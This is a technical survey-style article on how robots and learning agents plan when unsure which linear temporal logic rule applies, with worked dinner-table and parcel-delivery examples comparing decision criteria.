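# Planning and acting when the temporal rule is uncertain

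## Temporal rules and uncertainty about which rule applies

A temporal rule governs the whole course of a task, not only its end state. It may require that a robot eventually deliver a parcel, that it never enter a certain corridor, or that it report to a desk before it hands anything over. Robots and learning agents often have to act on such a rule without knowing exactly what it is. They infer it from examples, a person's feedback or a sentence of ordinary language. Several versions fit the evidence, so the agent has a probability for each version instead of one rule. Planning with uncertain specifications is the study of how such an agent should act.

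Shah, Li and Shah (2020) named the problem in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* and illustrated it with a robot that learns to set a dinner table. Suppose the teacher puts the dishes down before the cutlery in every demonstration. The order could be a social convention, which the robot should follow, or a coincidence. More demonstrations in the same order make a convention more likely but never certain. Only a demonstration in the other order would settle the question, and a teacher who follows a convention will not give one. When setting a table, the robot can satisfy both readings by always starting with the dishes, and it loses only some freedom in how it works. In other tasks, following the possible rule may take more time or battery, or prevent the robot from completing the task, and the robot then has to decide how much to give up for a rule that may not exist.

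### From evidence to a belief

The agent's *belief*, written P, is a probability distribution over a finite set of *candidate formulas*. One of them is assumed to be the *true formula*, the rule that the human intends. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) uses Bayes' theorem to compute a belief from demonstrations. It starts from a prior over rules and reweights each rule by how well it accounts for what the teacher did. The likelihood function favours specific rules. If an acceptable demonstration fits two rules, and one of them has one more condition, the demonstration is twice as likely under that rule. After five demonstrations of setting a table with the dishes first, the odds of a rule with a single ordering condition have risen by a factor of 2⁵ = 32 against the same rule without it. The same model can use feedback, in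 the form of labels that mark runs acceptable or unacceptable. If several experts each state a rule, every rule becomes a candidate. An ambiguous instruction can also produce several candidates. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) considers the command "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", which can mean that the robot must avoid region A in either case or only if it chooses C. The paper's program returns both formulas with plausibility scores, and dividing each score by the sum of all scores turns them into probabilities.

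These probabilities do not all mean the same thing. A posterior from demonstrations depends on the likelihood function, and in the inference paper Shah and colleagues describe theirs as a domain-independent proxy for the unknown true likelihood. Fushimi and colleagues' parser scores rank readings of a sentence, but nothing ensures that they match how often speakers intend each reading. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes a method for translating instructions into formulas with a correctness guarantee, which can fail if users read ambiguous instructions differently from the people who supplied the calibration data. When experts disagree, there may be no single true rule, and P then measures something closer to the experts' support for a rule than to credence that it is the true one.

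The demonstrations may also be faulty. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) allow for sensor faults and lost data by considering records close to the observed one, and look for a minimal formula that fits at least one such record per demonstration. They look for a good formula rather than a distribution over rival formulas, so a planner using the result would have no measure of how close the alternatives came. The criteria for acting on a belief take P as given, however it was obtained, and none of them provides a way to detect that P is badly wrong or that the true formula is missing from the candidates.

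### Traces and formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, is a formal language for rules about sequences of events. Its formulas apply to a *trace*, a step-by-step record of which basic statements were true during a run. If the statements *plate* and *fork* each mean that the object is in its place, a robot that puts down the plate and then the fork produces the trace ∅, {plate}, {plate, fork}.

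Formulas combine basic statements with ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), and with operators that refer to time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, a review of the field, give the standard definitions, which in plain words come to this:

- F p, "eventually p": p is true at some step, now or later.
- G p, "always p": p is true at every step from now on.
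- p U q, "p until q": q is true at some step, and p is true at every step before that one.

In the PUnS paper, Shah and colleagues define *until* slightly more strictly, so that p must also hold at the step when q becomes true. For a rule about the order of two events, the definitions differ only if both events can happen at the same step.

The doubt in the dinner-table example is between two formulas. The bare task is F plate ∧ F fork. The convention is F plate ∧ F fork ∧ (¬fork U plate), which adds that there is no fork until there is a plate. A robot that begins with the fork produces ∅, {fork}, {plate, fork}, which satisfies the bare task but breaks the convention. The plate-first trace satisfies both formulas, and all the teacher's demonstrations are plate-first, so every demonstration fits both. The candidates in the 2019 inference work of Shah and colleagues are all built this way,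 using "and" to join some conditions under G, some subtasks under F and some ordering constraints with U.

LTL was originally defined over infinite traces, which suit a robot on permanent patrol, but many tasks end. *Temporal Logics Over Finite Traces with Uncertainty (Full Version)* (Maggi, Montali and Peñaloza, 2020) uses the finite-trace version of LTL for runs that will eventually stop, even if the number of steps is unknown. In this version, F p is false if the run stops before p comes true.

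### What part of a run can settle

A formula is *co-safe* if a finite stretch of trace is always enough to confirm it. F deliver is co-safe because the parcel's arrival confirms it, whatever the robot does afterwards. A formula is *safe* if a finite stretch is always enough to refute it. G ¬corridor is safe because one step into the corridor refutes it, though it cannot be confirmed until the run is over. In the PUnS paper, Shah and colleagues give a grammar for each class. Basic statements and their negations, combined with "and", "or", "next", F and U, always produce co-safe formulas. Replacing F and U with G and "release" (the dual of *until*) produces safe ones. Every candidate in their framework is a safe part joined to a co-safe part.

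The ordering constraint ¬fork U plate belongs to the co-safe grammar, since a plate that arrives first confirms it, but a fork that arrives first refutes it just as permanently. Under F deliver alone, the robot can still succeed until the run ends, so it fails only if it never delivers. With a prohibition or an ordering constraint, a single step can violate the rule, and no later action can undo the violation.

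*Progression* keeps track of where a formula stands. It rewrites the formula after each step into what must still hold from then on. More exactly, if α_t is the set of statements true at step t, a trace satisfies φ from step t onwards if and only if it satisfies Prog(φ, α_t) from step t + 1 onwards. The rewriting rule for *until* is

Prog(p U q, α_t) = Prog(q, α_t) ∨ (Prog(p, α_t) ∧ (p U q)).

If q is true now, the constraint is satisfied. If q is false but p is true, the constraint carries over unchanged. If both are false, the constraint is violated.

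If the robot puts down the plate first under the convention F plate ∧ F fork ∧ (¬fork U plate), it satisfies F plate and the ordering constraint, and only F fork remains. If it puts down the fork first, it violates the ordering constraint, and the whole formula becomes false. That same step reduces the bare task F plate ∧ F fork to F plate. Because the same action can affect candidate formulas differently, an agent with a belief over them has to progress them all in parallel. Shah and colleagues assemble the results into a reward machine, a finite automaton that tracks progress on the task and gives reward according to its state.

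### Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about the rule

Most research described as being about "uncertainty" and "temporal logic" assumes that the formula is known and the world is uncertain, unlike in the dinner-table problem. This is still true of work from 2025 and 2026. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) considers an agent that is given one LTL formula but does not know how its actions change the environment. The agent holds a belief over the transition probabilities and updates it with every transition it observes. In *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (Taheri and Aksaray, 2025), the robot knows that it must go to region 1 and then to region 2, but has only a probabilistic idea of where those regions are. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal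 Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (Han, Verhagen and colleagues, 2026) uses "belief" to mean a distribution over the robot's own state, and its planner sends the robot on detours to places where its sensors are more informative.

Models do not always assign probabilities to uncertainty about the world. In *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) model a robot on a hexagonal grid whose forward move succeeds with probability 0.8. A successful move may end in either of two cells, and the model does not specify how likely each one is. They look for the strategy with the highest guaranteed probability of satisfying the formula, whichever cells the robot lands in. The formula is again fixed. Maggi and colleagues put probabilities inside the logic, so that a formula can express that a package will eventually arrive with probability 0.95. These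 probabilities also describe how events may unfold, not which formula applies. The review by Tumova and colleagues sorts uncertainty into noisy perception, external disturbances and physical interaction. It covers learning formulas from demonstrations as one way to design a specification, but does not class it under uncertainty.

A robot that is uncertain about the world can learn by acting in it, for example by trying a door to see whether it opens. But driving through a corridor doesn't teach it whether the corridor was off limits unless somebody reacts. Uncertainty about the rule also makes it unclear what counts as success. When the formula is known and only the world is uncertain, the aim is to maximize the probability that the run satisfies the formula. When the rule is uncertain, even a complete and perfectly observed trace can satisfy one candidate and violate another.

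A modeller can formally treat the true formula as a hidden variable in the world, with probabilities P. But a planner that then maximizes the overall probability of success averages over the candidate formulas, so this approach assumes that averaging is the right way to handle the uncertainty instead of justifying it.

### Why a belief has no single way of being satisfied

A finished run either satisfies a single LTL formula or violates it. LTL doesn't define what it means to satisfy a probability distribution over formulas, because probabilities are not part of the logic. Suppose there are three candidate formulas, and one run satisfies only the most likely one while another run satisfies only the other two. Which run better satisfies the belief depends on whether one considers only the most likely formula, counts the satisfied formulas or adds up their probabilities. In the PUnS paper,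 Shah and colleagues accept that there is no single definition of satisfying a belief, propose four criteria and let the choice depend on the application.

Comparing criteria calls for a common set of numbers. Write π for a plan and φ_i for candidate number i. The *satisfaction probability* of candidate i under plan π is

s_i(π) = Pr(a run under plan π satisfies φ_i).

Everything uncertain about the world goes into this number: slipping wheels, closed doors, a weak battery. Doubt about the rule stays outside it and shows up only as the difference between s_1, s_2 and so on. The *best achievable value* for candidate i is the highest satisfaction probability that any plan reaches for it:

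v_i* = max over π of s_i(π).

Finding v_i* is an ordinary planning problem with one formula, the kind that Hau and Abate set out to solve. Research on uncertain worlds therefore supplies the inputs for planning when the rule is uncertain. In a model like that of Yu and colleagues, where some outcomes have no probabilities, s_i(π) would be the lowest probability over all the ways those outcomes could turn out.

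The satisfaction probabilities of one plan need not add up to 1, since a single run can satisfy several candidates at once. The best achievable values for the candidates usually come from different plans, so there may be no single plan that attains them all. In addition, s_i(π) does not distinguish between kinds of failure, so a run that leaves the parcel undelivered counts the same as one that delivers it through a forbidden corridor.

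### The delivery example

A small invented case makes it possible to compare the criteria on the same figures. A robot has to bring a parcel to a recipient in another part of a building. The direct way leads through a corridor, and a longer detour avoids it. There is also a desk where visitors check in. The robot has three candidate formulas:

- φ1 = F deliver. The robot must deliver the parcel, by whatever route.
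- φ2 = F deliver ∧ G ¬corridor. It must deliver the parcel and never enter the corridor.
- φ3 = F deliver ∧ (¬deliver U checkin). It must deliver the parcel, and not before checking in at the desk.

Belief A assigns these candidates the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so the plain delivery rule is the most likely, but the corridor ban is a serious possibility. Belief B assigns them (0.9, 0.07, 0.03), so the robot is nearly sure of the plain rule.

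The robot can choose among four plans, with these satisfaction probabilities:

| Plan | φ1: deliver | φ2: deliver, avoid the corridor | φ3: deliver after check-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: direct, through the corridor | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| b: detour | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| c: detour with check-in | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| d: corridor with check-in | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Best achievable value | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.35 |

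Plans a and d always enter the corridor, so φ2 has probability 0 under both. Plans a and b skip the desk, so they never satisfy φ3. The figures for plans c and d are low because the visit to the desk drains the battery, and the robot usually stops before it reaches the recipient. Plan d does slightly better than plan c because its route is shorter.

The three rules do not contradict one another, since a run that stays out of the corridor, checks in and then delivers satisfies all of them. Plan c produces such a run three times in ten. The rules conflict in practice only because of the battery. Any run that satisfies φ2 or φ3 also satisfies φ1, so no plan has a higher figure in the φ2 or φ3 column than in the φ1 column. The plans also fail in different ways. If φ2 is the true formula, plan a breaks the rule in every run but still delivers the parcel in 95 of 100. Plan c never enters the corridor,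 but it fails to deliver the parcel in 70 of 100 runs.

The robot can only follow one of these four plans or choose among them at random. The satisfaction probabilities of a random mixture are the weighted averages of the rows. For example, a robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between plans a and b satisfies φ1 with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.875, φ2 with probability 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and φ3 with probability 0. Mixing cannot raise any of the best achievable values, because an average never exceeds its largest term.

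Plan a is best for φ1, plan b for φ2 and plan d for φ3. Only plan c has some chance of success under every candidate rule. No plan does at least as well as another under all three rules, so the robot cannot discard any of them until it chooses a criterion.

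## Acting on the most likely formula

The simplest way to act on a belief is to reduce it to one rule. The agent picks the candidate with the highest probability,

φ* = arg max over i of P(φ_i),

and follows the plan with the highest satisfaction probability for φ*, as if the other candidates did not exist. This is one of the four criteria that Shah and colleagues propose. Their agent gets a reward of 1 for a run that satisfies φ* and −1 for any other run.

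No other criterion leads to a smaller planning problem. In the dinner-table experiment of Shah and colleagues, the belief covered 25 formulas. The automaton that tracks all 25 has 3,025 states, while the one for the most likely formula has 193. Combining each automaton with the 256 possible states of the table gives the planner 774,400 and 49,408 states respectively. A person can also read a single formula and object to it before the robot moves, and existing planners for LTL tasks take a single formula as input. Shah and colleagues suggest using the most likely formula when a few formulas hold most of the probability and time or computing power is short.

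### Single formulas in current practice

Many systems act on one formula without forming a belief over the alternatives, because the component that infers the rule outputs only one. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard version of the learning problem, which is to find the shortest formula that accepts one given set of traces and rejects another. This formula is also the most likely one if shorter formulas have higher prior probability and the labels contain no errors. Under those conditions, the labels rule out every formula that doesn't fit them and leave the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

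That assumption about short formulas can be poor. Fahim and colleagues prefer short formulas because people find them easier to interpret, but that does not make them more likely to be true. Suppose the teacher in the dinner-table example gives five good runs that place the plate first and one bad run that stops after the plate. The shortest formula that separates the good runs from the bad one is F fork, which leaves out both the plate and the order.

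*Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell et al., 2026) describes a similar failure. A developer who hopes to recover G(a → F b), "every a is followed by a b", may get a ∨ ¬b, which concerns only the first step. The learned formula can go straight into a synthesis tool, which builds a controller guaranteed to satisfy it, so no later step corrects the mistake. On 60 benchmarks from a synthesis competition, an existing learner of minimal formulas found 18 formulas within the time limit, and each was either impossible for any controller to guarantee or so trivial that a single-state controller was enough. Kouteili and colleagues' own tool searches only formulas of a fixed shape that suits controllers, but it too returns the first formula that fits.

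*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) shows how much a learner can leave out by returning a single formula. Its learner also starts from the smallest formula that fits, but it keeps the other formulas that fit, searching up to 5.1 million candidates. After ten labelled traces, it needed 6.2 more labels on average to rule out all the alternatives.

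Most systems that translate ordinary language into logic give the planner a single formula. In *LTLCodeGen* (2025), a language model turns an instruction into one LTL formula, and a motion planner looks for a path that satisfies it. In *T3 Planner* (2025), annotators who know formal methods check the model's formula before the robot plans with it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe in *SCP-NL2TL* that most translators learn a distribution over formulas but output only the most likely one, because a planner executes one formula rather than a set.

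The most likely formula is often wrong. Wang and colleagues report error rates of about 48% for GPT-5.2 with twenty examples in its prompt, 15% for a fine-tuned LLaMA model and 2% for a fine-tuned T5 model. The models translated into different logics, so these rates can't be used to rank them. Some errors are unavoidable for a translator that always gives the same formula for the same instruction, because the benchmarks contain 114 instructions that appear with conflicting reference formulas. *LTLGuard* (2026) also reports requirements with several plausible formulas that are not equivalent.

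### Naming the right rule and following it

Picking φ* minimizes the probability, 1 − P(φ*), that the agent plans for the wrong formula. That would be the right aim if the agent only had to identify the true formula, but it has to act, and a plan made for the wrong formula may still satisfy the true one.

This happens in the delivery example. Under belief A, φ1 (deliver by any route) has probability 0.6, so the agent picks it and takes plan a through the corridor. If it planned for φ2 (deliver and avoid the corridor), it would have the wrong formula with probability 0.7 rather than 0.4. But the best plan for φ2 is plan b, the detour, which satisfies either formula in 80 runs out of 100. Averaged over the belief, plan a satisfies the true formula with probability 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, and plan b does so with probability (0.6 + 0.3) × 0.8 = 0.72.

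There is still a guarantee, and it depends on how dominant the top formula is. Write p for P(φ*), v* for the best achievable value of φ*, and π* for the plan that reaches it. The expected satisfaction of π* is

p · v* + (the other candidates' satisfaction probabilities under π*, weighted by P) ≥ p · v*,

because the second term cannot be negative. Any other plan reaches at most v* on the top formula and at most 1 on each of the others, so its expected satisfaction is at most p · v* + (1 − p). Subtracting the first bound from the second shows that no plan can beat π* by more than 1 − p.

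Under belief A, the guarantee is that plan a's expected satisfaction is at least 0.57 and its shortfall is at most 0.4. Plan a satisfies only φ1, so its expected satisfaction is exactly 0.57, and its actual shortfall against plan b is 0.15. Under belief B, p is 0.9 and the agent again takes plan a, which is now the right choice because its expected satisfaction is 0.855, compared with 0.776 for plan b.

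The choice between these two plans turns on one ratio. Both plans always fail φ3, so its probability drops out, and plan a has the higher expected satisfaction when

0.95 · P(φ1) > 0.8 · (P(φ1) + P(φ2)), that is, when P(φ2)/P(φ1) < 0.15/0.8 = 0.1875.

The ratio is 0.5 under belief A and about 0.08 under belief B. An agent that acts on the most likely formula switches from plan a to plan b only when the ratio passes 1. If φ3 keeps its probability of 0.1, the agent takes the corridor whenever the probability of φ1 is above 0.45, but the corridor has a higher expected satisfaction than the detour only when that probability is above about 0.76.

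The shortfall can be as large as 1 − p. Suppose a robot that never drops anything assigns probability 0.51 to the bare dinner-table task and 0.49 to the plate-first convention. If it considers only the bare task, it has no reason to start with the plate, and if it starts with the fork, its expected satisfaction is 0.51 instead of 1. The robot could avoid this loss, without reducing its chance of satisfying φ*, by using the other candidate formulas to choose among plans that satisfy φ* equally well. In the dinner-table experiment, where the true formula ranked fourth, the top formula lacked one of the true ordering constraints, and the robot broke that constraint in about half of its simulated runs.

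The guarantee also averages over the belief, so it doesn't cover the specific case where the corridor ban is the true rule. In that case, plan a breaks the rule in every run. The guarantee is also weak when the belief is spread out, because with 25 candidates the top probability can be as low as 0.04.

### Duplicate formulas split the vote

The agent's choice can depend on how the candidate formulas are written. Suppose it gives F deliver probability 0.4 and divides the rest equally between F deliver ∧ G ¬corridor and F deliver ∧ ¬F corridor. "Always outside the corridor" and "not eventually in the corridor" mean the same thing, so the ban on the corridor has probability 0.6. But each way of writing it has only 0.3, so the agent picks F deliver. It takes plan a, which satisfies the true formula with probability 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. Plan b would have satisfied it with probability 0.8, whether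 or not there is a ban.

The fix is to merge equivalent formulas and add up their probabilities before choosing one. Two formulas are equivalent if exactly the same traces satisfy them. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) uses the software library Spot to test for equivalence when it scores translations, so that a correct formula in an unexpected form still counts as correct.

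*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) groups equivalent formulas before planning. A language model restates each command in 20 ways, and a fine-tuned model samples 10 formulas for each restatement. The system then uses Spot to sort the 200 formulas into groups of equivalents and passes on a formula from the largest group. If it counted exact strings instead, the count for a correct meaning could be split across several ways of writing it, and a wrong formula could then be the most common. *ConformalNL2LTL*, which builds a formula piece by piece, merges answers more loosely. If the similarity between two of the language model's answers for the next piece is above a threshold, the program replaces the rarer one with the more common one and counts again. This could also merge answers that differ in meaning.

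An exact test of whether two formulas are equivalent can take a lot of computation. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026), a paper on turning formulas into automata, uses a faster test that treats each outermost temporal part of a formula as an unanalysed variable and compares only the "and", "or" and "not" structure around them. This test never matches two formulas with different meanings, but it misses some equivalent ones. For example, it treats a U b and a U b ∧ F b as different because it cannot detect that a U b implies F b. When an agent holds a belief over formulas, a missed match leaves the probability of a single rule split between equivalent formulas.

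Other shortcuts merge too many formulas. To save memory, Bathie and colleagues' learner keeps only one formula from any set that agrees at every step of the training traces. This is harmless when the aim is to find one short formula that fits. But the bare dinner-table task and the plate-first convention agree at every step of a plate-first demonstration, so merging the formulas in a belief this way would remove the uncertainty that the robot has to deal with.

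Logically different formulas can describe the same task for a particular robot. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) calls two formulas equivalent for a robot if they agree on every trace the robot can produce, and Roy and Huang use the same idea when they restrict their learner to traces possible in a given environment. If the recipient in the delivery example sat behind a door that opens only after check-in, every delivery would come after a check-in. F deliver and φ3 would then be the same task, and their probabilities under belief A could be added to give 0.7, but only for that building.

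Merging does not help when formulas overlap but are not equivalent. Suppose the two candidates at 0.3 are F deliver ∧ G ¬corridor and F deliver ∧ (¬corridor U deliver). The second bans the corridor only until the parcel arrives. A robot that delivers by the detour and drives back through the corridor violates the first formula but satisfies the second, so the agent may not merge them. It picks F deliver again, even though the corridor is off limits on the way to the recipient with probability 0.6 and plan b would satisfy all three candidates in 80 of 100 runs.

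Merging also doesn't help if the probabilities are wrong. Wu and colleagues argue that majority voting gives high confidence once a model translates correctly more than half the time, but this requires the model's mistakes to be largely independent. Wang and colleagues drew five translations of each instruction. Even when the samples agreed, 37.5% of the translations into signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with time limits, were wrong. Their system can therefore withhold a doubtful formula. An agent that took the share of agreeing samples as p would set p to 1 in these cases, and the guarantee would rule out a shortfall that is common.

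### When one formula is enough

If one formula, after merging, holds nearly all the probability, the agent loses little by planning for it alone. If its probability p is 0.98, no other plan can improve expected satisfaction by more than 0.02. This bound treats all violations as equally bad, so it may not be enough if one of the unlikely rules forbids something disastrous.

Acting on the most likely formula can also be sound when its probability is lower, if it implies all the others. Every run that satisfies φ* then satisfies the true formula too. The expected satisfaction of π* is at least v* rather than p · v*, and the largest possible shortfall falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − v*). If the robot can satisfy φ* with certainty, the shortfall is zero.

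Shah and colleagues describe a case of this kind, in which the strictest of three formulas is also the most probable, and conclude that all four of their criteria lead the agent to aim for it. The criteria can disagree when the strict formula is hard to satisfy. Suppose the delivery robot gives φ3, the check-in rule, a probability of 0.6 and φ1 the remaining 0.4. φ3 implies φ1, and an agent acting on φ3 takes plan d, which satisfies both formulas with probability 0.35. Plan a ignores the desk and satisfies only φ1, but its expected satisfaction is slightly higher, at 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. Plan d has the advantage of never delivering the parcel without checking in.

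Under beliefs A and B, by contrast, φ2 and φ3 both imply φ1, so satisfying the most likely formula does not guarantee satisfying the stricter ones, and the agent has to rely on p being high. The inference method influences which situation arises. The likelihood function of Shah and colleagues favours specific rules, which raises the probability of strict formulas, though not enough to make one the most likely in the dinner-table belief. A learner of minimal formulas can favour weaker ones instead, because it leaves out any condition that the examples do not require. In the dinner-table example, such a learner would return F fork, which both the bare task and the plate-first convention imply, and a robot can satisfy F fork without touching the plate.

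## Maximizing expected satisfaction

An agent can also compare plans directly, without choosing a formula first. It computes the expected satisfaction of each plan π,

E(π) = Σ P(φ_i) · s_i(π), summed over all candidates i,

and follows the plan with the highest value. The sum is the probability that the run satisfies the true formula, provided that the belief is right. It also has to make no difference to the run which formula is true. That condition would fail if a guard turned the robot back from the corridor whenever the ban was real.

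Under belief A, the values of plans a to d are 0.57, 0.72, 0.30 and (0.6 + 0.1) × 0.35 = 0.245, so the robot chooses plan b, the detour. Under belief B, the values are 0.855, 0.776, 0.30 and about 0.326, so it chooses plan a, the corridor. Choosing randomly between plans cannot give a higher expected value than the best single plan.

Duplicate formulas do no harm here, because their probabilities add up in the sum. The criterion can select a plan that is not the best for any candidate. For example, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for φ1, φ2 and φ3, plan c has the highest expected satisfaction, at 0.30 against 0.28 for plan d, but an agent that plans for a single candidate would never choose plan c.

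### A score for each ending

Each completed run can be given a score, which is the total probability of the candidates that it satisfies. The expected satisfaction of a plan is the average score of its runs. In the delivery example, a run can end in five ways:

| How the run ends | Candidates satisfied | Score, belief A | Score, belief B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delivery | none | 0 | 0 |
| Delivery, corridor used, no check-in first | φ1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
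| Delivery, corridor used, check-in first | φ1, φ3 | 0.7 | 0.93 |
| Delivery, corridor avoided, no check-in first | φ1, φ2 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| Delivery, corridor avoided, check-in first | φ1, φ2, φ3 | 1 | 1 |

A single LTL formula can only divide these endings into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so it cannot reproduce the scores. Under belief A, the plans rank b, a, c, d from best to worst. No formula that judges runs only by these five endings can produce this ranking. If it accepted deliveries through the corridor without check-in, plan a would do at least as well as plan b, and if it rejected them, plan a would do no better than plan c. Joining the candidates with "and" leads the robot to plan c, and joining them with "or" leads it to plan a.

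Ordinary reward functions are easier to average than LTL formulas, because a trace either satisfies a formula or does not. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) adapts a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir, which showed that an agent unsure of its reward function maximizes its expected return by planning for the average of the possible functions, weighted by their probabilities. This works because an average of reward functions is itself a reward function. If a state is worth 1 under one function and 0 under another, and both are equally likely, it is worth 0.5 on average.

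The result applies to formulas once the agent's state includes its progress on every candidate formula, because the scores are then rewards attached to states. The reward machine of Shah and colleagues works this way. Their small example has two formulas that both forbid a place T0. The first has probability 0.7 and also requires a visit to W2. The second has probability 0.3 and also requires a visit to W1 before W2. The machine has three terminal states, with rewards of 1.0 if the run satisfies both formulas, 0.4 if it satisfies only the more likely one, and −1.0 if it violates both. The 0.4 is 0.7 − 0.3, because their scoring counts a violated formula as −1.

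If some plan is certain to satisfy all the candidates, the agent can still plan for a single formula by joining the candidates with "and".

### Why the PUnS paper calls it "minimum regret"

In the PUnS paper, Shah and colleagues call this criterion "minimum regret", although their formula contains no regret term. They define it as maximizing the "hypothesis-averaged satisfaction" of the formulas and consider it the natural choice when the belief comes from demonstrations. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) use the same name in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*.

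The name can be justified if regret means v_i* − s_i(π), the satisfaction probability that the agent gives up under candidate i by not having planned for it alone. Averaged over the belief, the regret of plan π is

Σ P(φ_i) · (v_i* − s_i(π)) = Σ P(φ_i) · v_i* − E(π).

The first sum on the right doesn't depend on the plan, so the plan with the highest expected satisfaction also has the lowest expected regret. Under belief A, that sum is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.845. Subtracting each plan's expected satisfaction gives expected regrets of 0.275 for plan a, 0.125 for plan b, 0.545 for plan c and 0.6 for plan d. A robot that learns the true rule before it sets off would succeed with probability 0.845, so asking about the rule can raise the average success rate by at most 0.125 over plan b.

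The same equivalence appears in work on reward functions. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that planning for the average reward function minimizes expected regret, because a policy's value is linear in the rewards.

The equivalence holds for the average regret but not for the largest regret. Minimax regret minimizes the largest regret over all candidates without using their probabilities, so it selects plan b from the four plans under both beliefs, whereas minimizing expected regret selects plan a under belief B.

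### Scoring violations as −1

In the PUnS formula, a satisfied candidate counts as 1 and a violated one as −1, instead of 1 and 0. If a run satisfies candidates with total probability q, its reward is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. This rescaling does not change the order of the plans. Under belief A, the average rewards of plans a to d are 0.14, 0.44, −0.40 and −0.51. In their robot-training paper, Shah and colleagues convert the reward back to the probability that a run is acceptable, 0.5 × (1 + reward), so a reward of 0 means that the teacher is as likely to accept the run as to reject it.

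This holds only if every run counts as either satisfying or violating each candidate. When Shah and colleagues turn the criterion into a reward machine, they add a third value, 0, for a formula that the run has not yet settled, and the machine gives no reward until all the formulas are settled. A run in which the delivery robot's battery dies on the way neither satisfies nor violates F deliver, so it gets 0 rather than −1. The average rewards under belief A become 0.19, 0.64, 0.30 and 0.14. Plan b still has the highest average, but plan c moves ahead of plan a because its many undelivered parcels no longer count against it.

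Discounting can also change how the options rank. In their synthetic experiments, Shah and colleagues multiply rewards by 0.95 for every step of delay, which favours short runs. Under belief A, with scores from 0 to 1, a detour five steps longer than the corridor would be worth 0.72 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.557 relative to the corridor's 0.57, so the robot would choose the corridor. An agent that discounts no longer maximizes the probability of satisfying the true formula.

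### How much a wrong belief can cost

Let P be the agent's belief and Q the correct one. Their *total variation distance*, ε, is the largest difference between the probabilities P and Q assign to the same set of formulas. For a finite list of formulas, ε is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities P and Q assign to each formula, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn P into Q. Since every satisfaction probability lies between 0 and 1, replacing P with Q changes the expected satisfaction of any plan by at most ε.

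Write E_P and E_Q for expected satisfaction under the two beliefs, π_P for the plan that the agent chooses and π_Q for the plan that it should have chosen. Then

E_Q(π_Q) ≤ E_P(π_Q) + ε ≤ E_P(π_P) + ε ≤ E_Q(π_P) + 2ε.

Each outer step changes the belief, which changes expected satisfaction by at most ε. The middle step holds because π_P is the best plan under P. The agent therefore loses at most 2ε in expected satisfaction.

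The loss can reach the bound of 2ε. Suppose one plan always satisfies φ and never ψ, and another does the reverse. An agent that considers the two formulas equally likely may choose the plan for φ. If the correct probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, ε is 0.1 and the agent loses 0.2. The loss is usually smaller than the bound. Beliefs A and B are 0.3 apart, so the bound is 0.6, but a robot that holds belief B when A is correct loses only 0.15, and one that holds A when B is correct loses 0.079.

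The bound also shows when an error in the belief cannot change the choice of plan. If a plan leads all others by more than 2ε, it remains the best under every belief within ε of the current one. Plan b leads by 0.15 under belief A, so it remains the best as long as the belief is off by less than 0.075.

Similar bounds exist for other kinds of agent. Schwarzer and colleagues use the same two steps to show that a small error in a learned average reward causes only a small loss. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) studies Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly draws one possible world from its belief and takes the best action for it. The paper proves that if average rewards lie between 0 and 1, starting from a wrong belief reduces total reward by at most 2εH² over H steps, and that no bound of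 a smaller order holds in the worst case. The factor H² arises because the agent earns a reward at every step and keeps updating from what it observes. The bound of 2ε lacks this factor because the agent chooses one plan and the run succeeds or fails once.

The bound holds even if the true formula is missing from the candidates, as long as ε includes that formula's probability, but the agent cannot compute ε from its own belief. This is a particular problem for parser scores like those of Fushimi and colleagues, because expected satisfaction depends on the candidates' probabilities, not just their ranking. If a parser had produced belief A, cubing its scores would keep the candidates in the same order but change the probabilities to about 0.885, 0.111 and 0.004. Plan a would then have the higher expected satisfaction, at 0.841 against 0.797 for plan b.

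### Rules that the robot ignores or follows needlessly

A robot that maximizes expected satisfaction can ignore an unlikely rule entirely. Under belief A, φ3 has probability 0.1, and the robot chooses plan b, which never checks in before delivering. If φ3 is the true formula, the robot fails every time. φ3 has little effect on the choice because it is both unlikely and hard to satisfy. Even plan d, the best plan for φ3, gains only 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035 from it. If φ1 stays twice as likely as φ2, the probability of φ3 has to exceed about 0.62 before the robot visits the desk.

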